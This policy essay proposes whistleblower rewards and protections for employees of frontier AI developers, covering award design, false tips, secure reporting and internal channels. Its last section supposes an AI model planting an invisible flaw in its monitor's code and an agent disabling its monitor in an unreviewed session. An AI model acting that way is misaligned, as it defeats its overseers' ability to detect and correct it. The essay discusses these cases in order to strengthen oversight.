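Many of the dangers that worry insiders most aren't illegal, so reporting them leads to no penalty from which the insider could be paid a share. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't cover such risks.

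A supervisor could pay fixed awards instead. *AI and integrity*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, suggests a private prize of perhaps $100,000 a year for someone who has made a personal sacrifice for integrity in AI. That might be a welcome honour, but it is a twentieth of what Kokotajlo put at risk. A levy of $10 million a year on each of five developers could fund ten awards of $5 million a year.

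It is hard to decide which insiders have earned an award. Officials can't wait for a catastrophe to prove a warning right, because a successful warning prevents the catastrophe. They could pay once they have confirmed a specific fact that the company hadn't disclosed and have changed a decision because of it, for example by delaying a release or restricting what a system may do. They would still have to judge how serious the fact was, and an agency embarrassed at having missed the problem might be reluctant to pay the person who exposed it. A separate panel should therefore make the awards.

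Lawmakers could also require developers to tell the supervisor promptly about serious faults in their safety systems, and let the supervisor fine them a share of revenue if they knowingly failed to do so. The law would not have to specify how well a monitor must work. A company would break the law by keeping quiet after its engineers found a monitor failing, and an insider could prove the violation with a single message. SB 53 already forbids some false statements about catastrophic risk, but its $1 million limit on penalties applies to those too.

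Some employees might need only an assurance that reporting won't ruin them. A public fund could promise to replace the equity they lose if their employer retaliates against them for a good-faith report, then recover the money from the employer. It would pay only if the employer retaliated, and it wouldn't have to decide how dangerous the reported risk was. Private companies' shares are hard to value, but courts and tax authorities already have to value them. Ganz and Koch want courts to include lost equity in whistleblowers' compensation. A fund could pay before the case ended, which would matter a lot to someone without a salary.

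This guarantee seems the best place to start, with fixed awards for confirmed facts added later. Protection is also easier to pass than rewards. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, SB 53 won approval from some prominent opponents of the stricter California bill that the governor had vetoed. But *Certified Safe* (2024) had already called on Congress to offer rewards to frontier developers' staff and strengthen protection for their equity.

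### False reports, leaks and internal channels

Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm as long as the office rarely acts on them. The SEC handles tens of thousands of tips a year with a team of 30 to 50 people, which many observers consider far too small. An AI office would have fewer potential tipsters. Wang guessed that 1,386 signatures on a petition represented about 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier laboratories, which implies 14,000 to 17,000 people. If one in a hundred sent a tip each year, the office would receive roughly 150, and specialists could read every one.

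A false tip about an AI system can do damage before anyone imposes a penalty. A supervisor that hears of a hidden danger the day before a release may delay it while staff investigate, and a two-week delay could be worth a great deal to a rival. Someone who had bet on the release date might also profit. Supervisors should ask for a detail they can check within a day or two, and delay a release only if that detail proves correct or the possible harm is irreversible. They could also bar people who repeatedly send worthless claims, as the SEC did when it barred five people from its programme in 2025.

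Rewards can also encourage an insider to wait, because an award tied to the penalty may be larger after the violation has grown. The SEC cut eight awards in 2025 for unreasonable delay in reporting. With AI, the most valuable warning comes before any harm, so an award that starts at a set amount and shrinks with each month of delay would give better incentives than a share of the penalty.

A tip might contain a model's weights, instructions for making a pathogen or details of an unpatched flaw, so a public tip line would be an obvious target for spies. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on a draft report to California's governor, recommended a designated government hotline or office that could handle such material securely. It is safer still if the insider doesn't send the material at all. A supervisor with a legal right to the company's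 records only needs to know where to look, so the reporting form should ask for a file's name and date and tell people not to attach it. An agency without that right has to rely on whatever the insider brings out, which makes leaks much more likely.

The British regulators' fear that rewards would weaken internal channels is partly justified in AI, because a colleague can often fix a fault in an afternoon, while a supervisor might take weeks. An engineer who hopes for $5 million may prefer to tell the supervisor first. But so far, the prospect of money doesn't seem to have stopped people from speaking up at work. Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) interviewed 26 people who had brought cases against drug companies under the False Claims Act. Of the 22 who worked in the industry, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally.

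The SEC encourages internal reporting by paying more to people who do it. If they then go to the SEC within 120 days, it treats the information as if it had arrived on the day they reported internally. For AI, a limit of a few days might be more suitable, since a developer could train and release a model within 120 days.

Safety researchers are a special case, because finding faults is their job. The SEC generally doesn't pay auditors and compliance staff for what they learn at work, though it makes some exceptions. An AI reward programme that copied this rule would exclude many of the people most likely to notice a serious problem. A supervisor could instead limit payment to researchers who had reported the fault internally and whose company had failed to act on it.

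### What no insider knows

Rewards and protection can only get people to report what someone at the company has noticed. Both work best against concealment, and also work well against faults that the company's engineers understand but examiners would miss. If a model planted a flaw in the monitor's code that none of the engineers can see, nobody will report it, whatever the reward.

Engineers can still report that they don't understand the code. A company might tell its supervisor that experts reviewed the monitor, while those experts would admit in private that they had approved thousands of lines they couldn't follow. A tip like this would be one of the most useful a supervisor could receive, because it would show that the company's assurance was unfounded. A reward limited to proven faults wouldn't cover it, so the rules should also allow payment for showing that a claimed check never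 really took place.

Insiders will probably also see less of the work as AI agents do more of it. At Anthropic, people already review only a tiny share of the transcripts that automated systems flag. If an agent disables the monitor during a session whose transcript no one reviews, there may be no employee who knows enough to report it.
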